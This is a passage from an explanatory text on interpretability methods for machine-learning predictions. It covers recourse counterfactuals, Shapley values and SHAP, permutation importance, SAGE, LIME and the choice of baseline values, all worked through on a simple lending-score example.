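The assumption is much less plausible for recourse. One of their own examples, from a model of diabetes risk, gives the score a woman would have if her insulin level two hours after a test were 154.3. She cannot set her insulin level directly, and whatever she did to change it might also alter her weight or blood sugar. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, object that counterfactuals show people "where they need to get to, but not how to get there". They propose searching for the smallest action that leads to approval once its effects on other features are included, which requires a causal model of the applicant's circumstances. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) holds that without such a model, counterfactuals are mainly useful for auditing and debugging.

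However, causal knowledge would not protect the applicant from bad advice. Suppose that three in ten of the permanent jobs open to her pay a low income. If she takes one at random, she has a 70% chance of scoring 80 and a 30% chance of scoring 20. Suppose she could also cut her hours in her present job, which would lower her income without changing her contract. As long as the lender kept the same model, she would be certain to score 60 and get the loan. A program that searched for the most reliable action within her control would therefore recommend that she cut her hours and earn less.

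She would then have less money to live on and to repay the loan, but f includes neither fact. The lender could sensibly forbid the program to suggest a lower income when giving advice, but in an audit the same rule would hide the counterfactual that most clearly reveals a fault in the model.

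## How is one prediction divided among the features?

A counterfactual shows the refused applicant what would have changed her result. She could also ask how much each of her details contributed to her score of 40. The best-known way to answer this began in game theory as a rule for dividing a group's earnings among its members.

### Sharing a group's earnings

Suppose Ana can earn €60 alone, Ben can earn €20 alone, and together they earn €120. One way to divide the €120 is to pay each person what the pair would lose if that person left. Ana would get €100 and Ben €60, but that adds up to €160. *The Shapley Value*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives an extreme case in which a group earns 1 if everyone takes part and nothing otherwise. Every member is indispensable, so each could claim the whole payoff.

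In *A value for n-person games* (1953), Lloyd Shapley wanted to measure what taking part in a game is worth to a player. His solution amounts to adding the players one at a time, paying each the resulting change in total earnings, and averaging those payments over every possible order. If Ana joins first, she gets €60 and Ben gets the remaining €60. If Ben joins first, he gets €20 and Ana gets €100. On average, Ana gets €80 and Ben gets €40.

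For n players, the Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = sum, over all groups S without i, of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is what the group S earns, |S| is the number of its members, and n! means 1 × 2 × … × n, with 0! equal to 1. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. With three players, it is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S contains one of the other two players, and 1/3 when S contains both.

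This is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the whole payoff.
- **Symmetry:** two players who add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
- **Dummy:** a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- **Additivity:** if the same people play two games, each person's share of the combined payoff is the sum of their shares in the two games.

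Shapley himself had three axioms, because his version of efficiency includes the dummy condition, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Shapley value* shows.

To see why no other rule works, we can break any game into bonuses, each earned by a particular set of players only when all of them are present. Ana earns a bonus of €60 and Ben one of €20, and together they earn another €40. Players outside a set add nothing to its bonus, so they get none of it. The players in the set are interchangeable, so they share it equally. Additivity then requires adding up each player's shares, which gives Ana €60 + €20 = €80 and Ben €20 + €20 = €40.

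### From players to features

Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied this rule to single predictions in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (2010). The online textbook *Explanatory Model Analysis* credits them with the idea in its chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*. The features are the players, and the payoff is the prediction minus the average prediction. A value function, v, gives the model's average output when only some features are known.

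The Shapley calculation corrects a fault in methods that hide one feature at a time. Suppose a model outputs 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1, and both inputs are 1. If we hide either input, the output is still certain to be 1, so such a method would assign no importance to either. The Shapley calculation also includes the case where both inputs are hidden. If all four combinations of inputs are equally likely, the chance of a 1 is then only 3/4. The calculation divides the difference of 1/4 between this and the actual output equally, giving each input 1/8.

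Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, popularized the method under the name SHAP. They observed that six existing methods, including LIME, describe a prediction as a base value plus one number per feature. They argued that Shapley values are the only such numbers that meet a few reasonable conditions.

For the refused applicant, we can use marginal averaging, which keeps the known values and fills in the unknown ones from the population, ignoring any link between known and unknown values. A later section compares this with conditional averaging. The average score is 50 with nothing known, 60 given only her high income, 50 given only her temporary contract, and 40 given both. Knowing her postcode never changes the average.

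| Order | Change due to income | Change due to contract |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 60 − 50 = +10 | 40 − 60 = −20 |
| Contract first | 40 − 50 = −10 | 50 − 50 = 0 |
| Average | 0 | −10 |

The shares are therefore 0 for income, −10 for contract and 0 for postcode, which add up to 40 − 50. Income has a bonus of +10 on its own, and income and contract have a joint bonus of −20. The formula for the score does not determine how much of that −20 to attribute to income, but the symmetry axiom assigns it half.

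Income gets zero because its +10 and −10 cancel, even though a low income would have got her the loan. Postcode also gets zero, because the model never uses it.

The zero also depends on which output the calculation divides. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, the average is 0.5, and it stays at 0.5 when we know only her income or only her contract. Knowing both lowers it to 0, so each feature gets −0.25.

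### A gap in the proof

Lundberg and Lee relied on different conditions from Shapley's. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, had shown that one condition could replace additivity and the dummy axiom. This condition requires that if a player adds at least as much to every group in one game as in a second, the player's share must be at least as large in the first game as in the second. Lundberg and Lee called their version "consistency" and said that it made the symmetry axiom redundant.

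That is wrong. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, gives a counterexample. Its rule adds the features in one fixed order and gives each feature the change in the prediction when it is added. This meets all of Lundberg and Lee's conditions, but it can treat identical features differently. If either of two features alone gives 1 and both together give 3, the rule gives the first feature 1 and the second 2. For the refused applicant, it would give one of the first two rows in the table above, depending on the order.

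Van Batenburg also found that the published formula has incorrect weights, so in one example the shares add up to 1 instead of 2. He corrected the weights, restored symmetry as a separate condition, and gave a full proof. The standard Shapley formula still holds, but its equal treatment of features is an assumption and does not follow from consistency.

### The cost of averaging over every order

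An exact calculation needs the average prediction for every subset of the features, and the number of subsets doubles with each new feature. Thirty features have more than a billion. Štrumbelj and Kononenko therefore estimated each feature's share from random samples:

1. Pick a random order of the features and a random combination of feature values.
2. Replace the values of all features that come before the chosen feature in that order with those of the case to explain, and run the model.
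3. Replace the chosen feature's value too, and run the model again.
4. Record the difference between the two outputs, and average it over many repetitions.

For a model whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, they calculated that an estimate needs at most about 65,000 samples per feature to have a 99% chance of being within 0.01 of the true share. This number does not depend on how many features there are, but the procedure has to run once for each feature. On a laptop of the time, most explanations took less than a minute, but explaining one model's prediction on a dataset with 279 features took more than an hour. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP, covered in the next section, estimates all the shares at once by regression.

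In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) compared the SHAP software's output with exact Shapley values for models that allow exact calculation. The two almost never ranked the features in the same order, so small differences in rank may not mean much.

Decision trees allow a much faster exact calculation. Each path through a tree usually tests only some of the features, and only those affect whether a case reaches the end of the path. An algorithm can therefore work through the paths without listing every subset of features. The method extends to a forest because Shapley values are additive, which means the values for a sum of trees are the sums of the values for each tree.

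"Exact" here means exact for a particular value function. The original version for trees, TreeSHAP, fills in unknown features using the proportions of training cases that reach each end point, according to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020). Kernel SHAP uses marginal averaging, so the two can give different shares for the same prediction.

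### Importance for accuracy

SHAP divides a prediction among the features whether or not the prediction is correct. A developer deciding which data to keep collecting may instead want to know which features make the model accurate. Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in *Random Forests* (2001), measures how much worse a model predicts after someone shuffles one feature's values among the cases.

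We can apply this to the lending model, using its own scores as the target and squared error as the loss, so the error starts at zero. Shuffling income gives half of the applicants the wrong income. Among them, permanent workers' scores are off by 60 points and temporary workers' by 20, so the average squared error is (3,600 + 400) / 2 = 2,000 for this half and 1,000 for all applicants. Shuffling contract changes half of the scores by 40 points, for an average squared error of 800 over all applicants. Shuffling postcode leaves the error at zero.

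The scores of 1,000 and 800 are not shares of a total, because each includes the whole interaction between income and contract. Ian Covert, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee addressed this with SAGE, in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020). SAGE uses the Shapley formula, but the payoff is the reduction in average loss compared with giving everyone the average prediction. Kumar and colleagues point out that statisticians had already divided the R² of linear regressions in a similar way.

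For the lending model, predicting 50 for everyone gives an error of 500. With marginal averaging, knowing income alone reduces the error to 400, knowing contract alone leaves it at 500, and knowing both reduces it to zero. Income therefore reduces the error by 100 when added first and by 500 when added second, so its share is the average, 300. Contract reduces it by 0 when added first and by 400 when added second, so its share is 200. The shares add up to 500, the variance of the scores.

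The results change if the target is a real outcome. Suppose people's ability to repay, measured on the same scale, were 50 + 10·x1, and so depended only on income. The model's squared error would be 400 with or without shuffling contract, so contract's permutation importance would be zero. SAGE would give contract −200 and income −100. Their total is negative because the model would do worse than predicting 50 for everyone, which has an error of only 100. Income reduces the error by itself, but SAGE also assigns it half of the error that the interaction adds. The applicant's SHAP values would still be 0 and −10, since they don't depend on whether the model is right.

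### Do the axioms fit the question?

The argument for Shapley values is that they have desirable properties. This is one of the two kinds of argument that Bordt and colleagues describe, and it depends on whether people who ask for an explanation want those properties. Kumar and colleagues argue that they often don't.

"Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures" questions the additivity axiom, which a game theory textbook describes as "not nearly so innocent as the other two" in its list. The sum of two games may mean nothing to the person who wants an explanation. The paper also considers a model that multiplies independent features, each with an average of zero. Every feature then gets an equal share of the prediction, whatever its value. If two features have values of 10 and 0.1, the prediction is 1 and each feature gets 0.5.

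This is less strange than it sounds, because the average prediction stays at zero until we know both values. Dropping additivity can also make the division worse. Kumar and colleagues describe a rule that satisfies the other axioms and gives equal shares to all features that matter, even in a linear model. If two features moved a prediction by 30 and 1, this rule would give each 15.5, while their Shapley values would be 30 and 1.

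Their objection about contrasts is harder to answer. People who ask why usually have a particular contrast in mind, but SHAP compares the applicant's 40 with the average of 50, which no applicant scores. Kumar and colleagues discuss a remedy by Luke Merrick and Ankur Taly, which is to choose whom to compare her with. Unknown features then take that person's values:

| Compared with | Their score | Income's share | Contract's share |
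|---|---|---|---|
| High income, permanent | 80 | 0 | −40 |
| High income, temporary | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Low income, permanent | 20 | +20 | 0 |
| Low income, temporary | 60 | −20 | 0 |
| Average of the four | 50 | 0 | −10 |

The last row contains the SHAP values from before. If she is comparing herself with a colleague who has the same income and a permanent contract, −40 for contract is a clear answer and −10 is not. But a single comparison can still hide an effect. In the third row, switching to a temporary contract adds 40 points if her income is still low and removes 40 if it is already high, so contract gets zero.

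Shapley values also don't show people what to change. Kumar and colleagues give the example of the model f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The average prediction is 0. A person with x = 1 gets a prediction of 2, so the Shapley value of x is +2. She might conclude that a higher x would help, but 2 is the highest possible prediction, and any change to x would lower it.

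They also object that people prefer to cite necessary causes. In one example, a beetle grows long wings if the temperature is right and it has at least one of two mutations. For a beetle with both mutations, the temperature was necessary but neither mutation was, so people would cite the temperature. The Shapley formula splits the credit among all three, but its split is not very far from the human answer. If the baseline is a beetle with neither mutation at the wrong temperature, the temperature gets 2/3 of the credit and each mutation gets 1/6.

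Lundberg and Lee found some evidence that people share credit in this way. They told participants about a sickness score that is 5 with a fever or a cough alone, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. They also described three men who earned money based on the highest score any of them achieved. Participants divided the sickness score among the symptoms and the money among the men, and their answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with the other methods tested.

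The study supports the Shapley formula as a way of dividing credit, but the researchers asked people to divide it, so the results don't show that people would want an explanation in that form. The sickness score also illustrates the objection about action. A patient with both symptoms has a score of 2, and each symptom gets +1, but curing the cough would raise the score to 5.

Shapley values suit a person who wants to divide the gap between a prediction and a stated baseline into parts that add up to that gap. Kumar and colleagues accept that the values might also help developers decide what to investigate, but they cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output and still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment.

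### The objection from formal logic

Huang and Marques-Silva judge Shapley values by a stricter standard. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, meaning a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction but would not if any feature were removed. They show that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero and an irrelevant feature can have a nonzero one.

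One of their examples has three yes/no features. If the first is 1, the model outputs the second, and otherwise it outputs the third. For the input (1, 0, 1), the output is 0. The first two values guarantee this, so the third feature is irrelevant. But if all inputs are equally likely, the Shapley values are −1/4, −3/8 and +1/8. The third feature gets a share because the calculation includes cases where the first feature is unknown and the third might still decide the output.

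The lending example has the opposite problem, in that income belongs to the applicant's minimal sufficient set but has a share of zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, with any number of yes/no features, some models have an irrelevant feature with a higher Shapley value than a relevant one.

An obvious reply is that sufficient sets and Shapley values measure different things. A sufficient set shows which feature values guarantee a prediction, while a Shapley value shows how the average prediction changes as we learn more about the case. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva answer that a feature can matter most to a prediction and still get a Shapley value of zero, and that this contradicts what the method's supporters promised.

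Štrumbelj and Kononenko wrote that the axioms ensure that any effect a feature might have will show up in its contribution. But the dummy axiom guarantees only that a feature with no effect gets zero, and the income example shows that a feature with an effect can also get zero. This refutes a common reading of Shapley values, though they may still be useful to someone who reads them as averages.

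*The Explanation Game* (2025), a later paper from the same line of research, narrows the criticism to the value function that researchers usually choose, rather than the Shapley formula itself, and proposes a replacement based on logic. A simple value function of this kind would be 1 if the known features guarantee the decision and 0 if they don't. Learning another feature could never lower it, so positive and negative changes could not cancel, and only irrelevant features would get a score of zero.

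For the refused applicant, income and contract would each get 1/2 and postcode would get 0. These shares identify the features that settled the decision, but they don't show whether each feature raised or lowered her score, or by how many points. They can also be much harder to compute, as sufficient sets are for neural networks.

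## What does a straight-line approximation around one case show?

The best additive copy of the lending model, 50 + 10·x1, misses every applicant's score by 20 points. A copy that only has to match the model near one applicant can do better. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) turned this idea into LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which became one of the most widely used ways to explain single predictions.

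### How LIME works

To explain a prediction, the program goes through five steps:

1. It makes variations of the case. It deletes some words from a text, greys out some patches of a photograph, or gives some features in a table new values.
2. It runs the model on every variation.
3. It gives each variation a weight, which is larger the closer the variation is to the original.
4. It fits a linear model with only a few features to these predictions, so that errors on heavily weighted variations count most.
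5. It reports the coefficients of the linear model.

Formally, the explanation is the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

L(f, g, π) = sum, over all variations z, of π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²

The first term, L, measures how badly g reproduces f near the case. Each variation z has weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. A variation at distance σ gets 37% of the full weight, and one twice as far away gets less than 2%. The second term, Ω, penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues made it infinite for any g with more than K features, so nobody has to read more than K coefficients.

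Explaining one prediction by a forest of 1,000 trees, using 5,000 variations, took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one by an image network of the time took about ten minutes. Ribeiro and colleagues also noted limits to what these explanations can express. If a model labels every sepia photograph "retro", highlighting patches doesn't explain the label, because no single patch is responsible for it. And if the model bends sharply even close to the case, no linear model will be faithful to it, although the program can measure and report the misfit.

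### One applicant, many answers

The lending model has only eight profiles, so we can use them all instead of drawing variations at random. The refused applicant's own profile gets a weight of 1. For every other profile, we start from 1 and multiply by q for each feature that differs from hers. A small q means a narrow neighbourhood.

In this weighted population, income averages m and contract averages −m, where m = (1 − q)/(1 + q). The best linear substitute for the product x1·x2 is then −m·x1 + m·x2 + m², because what remains, (x1 − m)(x2 + m), is uncorrelated with both features. This gives

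g = 50 + 20m² + (10 − 20m)·x1 + 20m·x2

| q | Income coefficient | Contract coefficient | Weighted R² | g's score for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 | 0 | 0.20 | 60 |
| 1/3 | 0 | +10 | 0.25 | 45 |
| 1/9 | −6 | +16 | 0.67 | 40.8 |
| Close to 0 | −10 | +20 | Close to 1 | 40 |

Switching a feature moves it by two units, from −1 to +1 or back, so the effect of a switch is twice the coefficient. The first row matches partial dependence, in which a high income adds 20 points on average and contract adds nothing. The last row matches the applicant's two counterfactuals: a low income would add 20 points to her score, and a permanent contract would add 40. Between those rows, income's coefficient changes sign. Each row is the best fit for its weights, so whether a high income helped or hurt her depends on the choice of width.

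The software's default neighbourhood is fairly wide. According to *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), the software divides each numerical feature into four ranges and multiplies a variation's weight by a constant factor below 1 for every feature that falls outside the case's own range. This factor corresponds to q and equals exp(−1/(2ν²)) for a width of ν. The paper gives the default width as √(0.75d) for d features, while *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) gives 0.75√d. With three features, these widths would make q about 0.80 or 0.74, income's coefficient 7.8 or 7.1, and contract's 2.2 or 2.9. Either default would suggest that her high income was the main influence on her score and counted in her favour, although a low income would have got her the loan.

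Adding features does not make the default more local. Under either formula, a variation that differs from the case in every feature gets more than 40% of the full weight, however many features there are.

### The gradient as the narrowest neighbourhood

The last row of the table is the gradient, the list of the model's slopes at a single point. If we treat the features as numbers that can take any value, the slope for income is 10 + 20·x2, which is −10 for a temporary contract. The slope for contract is 20·x1, which is +20 for a high income. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) note in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* that a linear model's gradient is its list of weights, so it is the same for every case.

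Developers can compute gradients quickly for neural networks, without choosing a width or drawing variations. But a gradient describes only very small changes. Ribeiro and colleagues object that the gradient is close to zero when a classifier is very confident, which makes it hard to interpret. A decision tree's output is constant within each group, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. The lender's yes-or-no decision has the same problem. The applicant is still refused after a tiny change to her details, even though completely switching either her income or her contract would get her approved.

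Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular methods, including LIME, gradients and Kernel SHAP, all approximate the model with a linear one. The methods differ in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure error. SmoothGrad, one of the eight, averages the gradient over small random changes to the case and approaches the plain gradient as those changes shrink.

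They also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another in which its worst error is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error that any simple model of the same kind could achieve over all inputs. For the lending model, the narrowest neighbourhood gives 70 − 10·x1 + 20·x2, which is exact for three of the four combinations of income and contract but gives low earners with permanent contracts 100 points instead of 20. If the applicant used it to predict her score with a badly paid permanent job, she would expect an excellent score but get the lowest of the four. The widest neighbourhood gives 50 + 10·x1, which is wrong by 20 for everyone.

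Methods that disagree can therefore all be accurate, each in its own neighbourhood. Han and colleagues point out that looking for the "best" explanation is futile until someone has specified the neighbourhood.

### A feature that disappears

Nobody has a principled rule for choosing the width. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analysed a slightly simplified version of LIME. They found that when the model is linear, each coefficient is proportional to the model's slope for that feature, and unused features get zero, apart from sampling noise. However, the factor of proportionality differs between features and depends on the width.

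They tested this on the model 10·x1 − 10·x2, which ignores eight other features. At a width of 1, LIME gave the first feature about 11.4 and the second about −4.1, although both matter equally. At a width of 0.53, the second feature's coefficient fell to zero while the first feature's did not. A user would have concluded that the model ignored a feature that it relied on heavily.

The division into ranges causes this. LIME compares variations whose value is in the same range as the case's with those whose value is outside it. If that range is in the middle, the outside values lie on both sides, and at some widths their weighted average equals the average inside, so the feature seems to make no difference. Garreau and von Luxburg later showed that coefficients can also cancel in the default software.

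Choosing a very small width doesn't solve the problem. Nearly all the weight then goes to variations that fall in the same range as the case on every feature. The linear model's inputs are identical for all of these variations, so it can fit only a constant. As the width shrinks, the gradient is the limit only for versions of LIME that use the features' actual values, or for features like those in the lending model, where every change crosses from one category to another.

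### Explanations that change too easily

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, compared explanations of nearly identical inputs. For each input, they searched nearby for the one whose explanation differed most relative to its distance from the original. LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations for a linear classifier with two features, but their explanations for a small neural network varied considerably between neighbouring inputs. They also added slight noise to a picture of a handwritten digit. The network's confidence barely changed, but the explanations did, and LIME's changed dramatically.

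Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask whether an explanation should be stable if the model is not. In the lending example, the slope for income is −10 with a temporary contract and +30 with a permanent one, so an explanation that gave both groups the same number would be wrong for at least one of them. But LIME's ranges can also make explanations jump in ways that have little to do with the model. Garreau and von Luxburg show that two people whose values fall in the same ranges get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, while two people on either side of a boundary can get completely different ones.

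*When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) points out that LIME can also give different explanations for the same case, because it draws new variations on each run. This is the easiest kind of instability to reduce. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the coefficients settle on fixed values as the number of variations grows, and they recommend using as many as possible. Their guarantee requires far more variations when the neighbourhood is narrow, so a more local explanation is harder to estimate. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) finds a similar trade-off for a version of LIME without ranges. Halving the width of the neighbourhood doubles the paper's upper limit on how fast explanations can change from one input to the next.

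How much this matters depends on the task. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) ran LIME ten times for each case it explained. The results were very consistent for a model that detects faults in energy systems, but varied more for a neural network that predicts energy use, especially for cases near the boundary between two types of building.

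*ABLE* (2025) lists several remedies, such as GLIME and CALIME, that choose the variations more carefully. Others replace the linear model with a more flexible one. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* presents HF-LIME, which reproduced the black box more closely than LIME and with less variation in its error. Its fit was consistently good, but two runs could fit equally well and still produce different explanations.

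The underlying difficulty, described in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), is that the substitute has to be simple enough to read but flexible enough to follow the model. If we added the product of income and contract to the linear model, it would reproduce every lending score at any width, and its coefficients would stop changing. But the substitute would then be the lender's own formula, which was hard to interpret in the first place. *Regional Explanations* (2026) still lists the choice of width and the differences between runs among LIME's main limitations.

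### Wolves in the snow

The best-known evidence that LIME helps people comes from a study in which Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On another 60 photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

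They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were on photographs of a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which showed the patches that had most influenced each prediction, and answered again.

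| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is good evidence that LIME can expose a simple fault that people recognize once they see it. But the study had no comparison group that looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, so some of the change may have come from the second look. All the students judged a bad classifier, so the results don't show whether explanations would also have reduced their trust in a good one. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small.

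A larger experiment in the same paper did include a comparison. One program for telling Christian from atheist newsgroup posts correctly classified 94.0% of held-out posts but only 57.3% of new web pages, because it relied on words such as "Posting" in the message headers. A version trained without many of these words scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the web pages. Groups of 100 online workers saw explanations of both programs for a few documents and were good at picking the one that would do better on new pages. They did best with LIME, but they also did well with a cruder method that removes influential words until the prediction changes. Seeing which words mattered seems to have helped the workers more than the exact method used to identify them.

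### Shapley values from the same regression

Selbæk and Hammer (2026) point out in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* that LIME's coefficients are slopes, not contributions. To get a contribution, they multiply each coefficient by the difference between the case's value and the average. For the refused applicant at q = 1/3, this gives 0 for income and 10 × (−1 − 0) = −10 for contract, which are her Shapley values. The match at this width is a coincidence that depends on the model having only a two-way interaction. But Lundberg and Lee found weights that make a regression return the Shapley values of any model.

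In their version, each variation keeps some features and treats the rest as unknown, and the target is the model's average output given the known ones. There is no penalty for complexity. If there are M features and a variation keeps k of them, its weight is

(M − 1) / [ C(M, k) × k × (M − k) ]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of M. When k is 0 or M, the formula divides by zero, which amounts to an infinite weight. The linear model therefore has to match the average prediction and the case's own prediction exactly.

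For the applicant, we can leave out postcode. The fit has to give 50 with nothing known and 40 with both features known, so the two coefficients must add up to −10. Knowing only her income raises the average by 10, and knowing only her contract doesn't change it. These changes add up to 10, which is 20 too high. Both variations have the same weight, so the regression subtracts 10 from each change, giving coefficients of 0 for income and −10 for contract.

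Suppose we keep the same four averages but weight them as LIME would, with a factor of 1/4 for each unknown feature. The coefficients become −6 and −16, which add up to −22, although her score is only 10 below the average. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that a weighted regression guarantees that the shares add up to the right total only if both extreme weights are infinite.

*Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?* (2021) explains that LIME gives very little weight to variations that keep few of the original features. The Shapley weights are highest for variations that keep very few or nearly all of them. With 15 features, the Shapley weight of a variation that keeps one feature is 1,716 times that of one that keeps seven, and the same as that of one that keeps fourteen. Variations that keep very few features show what a feature does almost alone, while those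 that keep nearly all show what it adds when nearly everything else is known.

This regression is the basis of Kernel SHAP. In Lundberg and Lee's tests, it needed fewer runs of the model than Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling method to reach the same accuracy. Lundberg and Lee also present the result as a reason to prefer their weights, which follow from axioms, over LIME's rule of thumb. But the axioms concern how to divide a prediction. For someone who instead wants to know what happens near a case, a weight that falls with distance is a sensible choice.

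The choice of weights can change the sign of a feature's estimated effect. In an earlier paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2016) compared the two sets of weights on a decision tree with ten features. For some features, the estimated effect was positive with one set and negative with the other.

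## What values should the other features take?

Kernel SHAP and LIME both run the model on variations of a case in which some features are unknown. But the lending model needs three inputs and can't score an applicant from her contract alone. A method that examines some of her features has to fill in values for the others, and the choice of values can change the answer even if the rest of the method stays the same.

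Covert, Lundberg and Lee's *Explaining by Removing* finds that 26 explanation methods, including SHAP, LIME and permutation importance, all simulate removing features from a model and measure the result. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which output they measure, and how they summarize the changes.

### Four ways to leave out an income

Suppose we know that the refused applicant has a temporary contract and lives in district +1, but we treat her income as unknown. There are four common ways to get a score for her:

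| What happens to income | Score |
|---|---|
| Fixed baseline: use one chosen value, here low income | 60 |
| Marginal averaging: draw incomes from all applicants | 50 |
| Conditional averaging: draw incomes from applicants with the same contract and district | 42 |
| Retraining: fit a new model without income | 58 |

Half of all applicants have a high income, so marginal averaging gives (40 + 60) / 2 = 50. In her district the share is 90%, so conditional averaging gives 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 60 = 42.

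Retraining uses real outcomes, so we need to assume some. If people's ability to repay is 50 + 10·x1, as in the example about accuracy, the new model ignores contract and predicts 58 for people in district +1, which is their average ability to repay. Conditional averaging gives 42 because it averages the lender's scores instead. The two methods would agree if the lender's model were the best possible predictor of repayment, but it isn't.

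A fixed baseline takes the least computation, but the resulting explanation can depend on arbitrary details, such as how the features are coded. Several methods for images replace the missing values with zero. In the lending model, zero lies halfway between a temporary and a permanent contract, and using it as the baseline would give the applicant Shapley values of 0 for income and −10 for contract, the same as marginal averaging. If the lender had coded each feature as 0 or 1, zero would mean a low income and a temporary contract. Her Shapley values would then be −20 for income and 0 for contract, although every applicant's score would be the same.

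When LIME's version for tables removes a feature, it draws only replacement values that differ from the applicant's own, so it always switches a feature that has two possible values. *Explaining by Removing* argues that this doesn't fully remove the feature, because the result still depends on the applicant's original value.

### A share for a feature that the model ignores

The partial dependence of postcode is flat at 50, although the districts average 58 and 42, because partial dependence uses marginal averaging and the district averages are conditional. The same difference affects the Shapley values of the refused applicant. These are the average scores for each set of known features:

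| Known features | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 |
| Income | 60 | 60 |
| Contract | 50 | 50 |
| Postcode | 50 | 58 |
| Income and contract | 40 | 40 |
| Income and postcode | 60 | 60 |
| Contract and postcode | 50 | 42 |
| All three | 40 | 40 |

Only two rows differ, but they change every share:

| | Income | Contract | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley values | 0 | −10 | 0 |
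| Conditional Shapley values | 4/3 | −38/3 | 4/3 |

Postcode gets a share because it carries information about income while income is unknown. In a third of the orders, postcode comes first and raises the average by 8. In a sixth, it comes after contract but before income and lowers the average by 8. Once income is known, postcode adds nothing, so its share is 8/3 − 8/6 = 4/3.

The sign of postcode's share depends on whether we divide the score or the decision, even though the model uses postcode for neither. Her postcode appeared to help her score. If we instead divide the decision, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0, postcode gets −1/15 and appears to have counted against her.

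A regulator who asks whether the model uses postcode needs the marginal version, which always assigns zero to a feature the model doesn't use. The conditional version suits someone who wants to know what they can infer about the score from postcode when other details are missing. Neither version shows the 16-point gap between the districts.

### True to the model or true to the data

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages but approximated them with marginal ones, which are much easier to compute. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argued that the marginal averages are the right quantity. They treat the model's inputs as causes of its output, and distinguish the facts about a person from the values entered into the model. Entering a different income doesn't change the postcode in the file. They conclude that to find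 the effect of an input, we should set it by hand and let the other inputs vary as they normally do, which is marginal averaging. This requires no assumptions about how income and postcode affect each other in real life.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), by contrast, warned in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* that treating features as independent may give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. They extended Kernel SHAP to handle dependent features.

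Both papers report experiments in which their preferred version is more accurate, but they measure accuracy against different targets. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and defined a feature's correct share as its weight times its distance from the average, which for a linear model is exactly the marginal Shapley value. Aas and colleagues measured how closely their method approximated the "true Shapley values", meaning the conditional ones. Such experiments can show how well a program estimates a quantity, but not which quantity to prefer.

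*Explaining by Removing* gives a more principled argument for conditional averaging. Someone who knows only that an applicant lives in district +1 should expect a score of 58, because that is the average there. Expecting 50 would make sense only if income and postcode were unrelated. The paper proves that only conditional averaging extends a model to missing features while obeying the rules of probability for the actual population. It also acknowledges that features the model doesn't use can then look important, and that other approaches may be better for studying how the model calculates its predictions.

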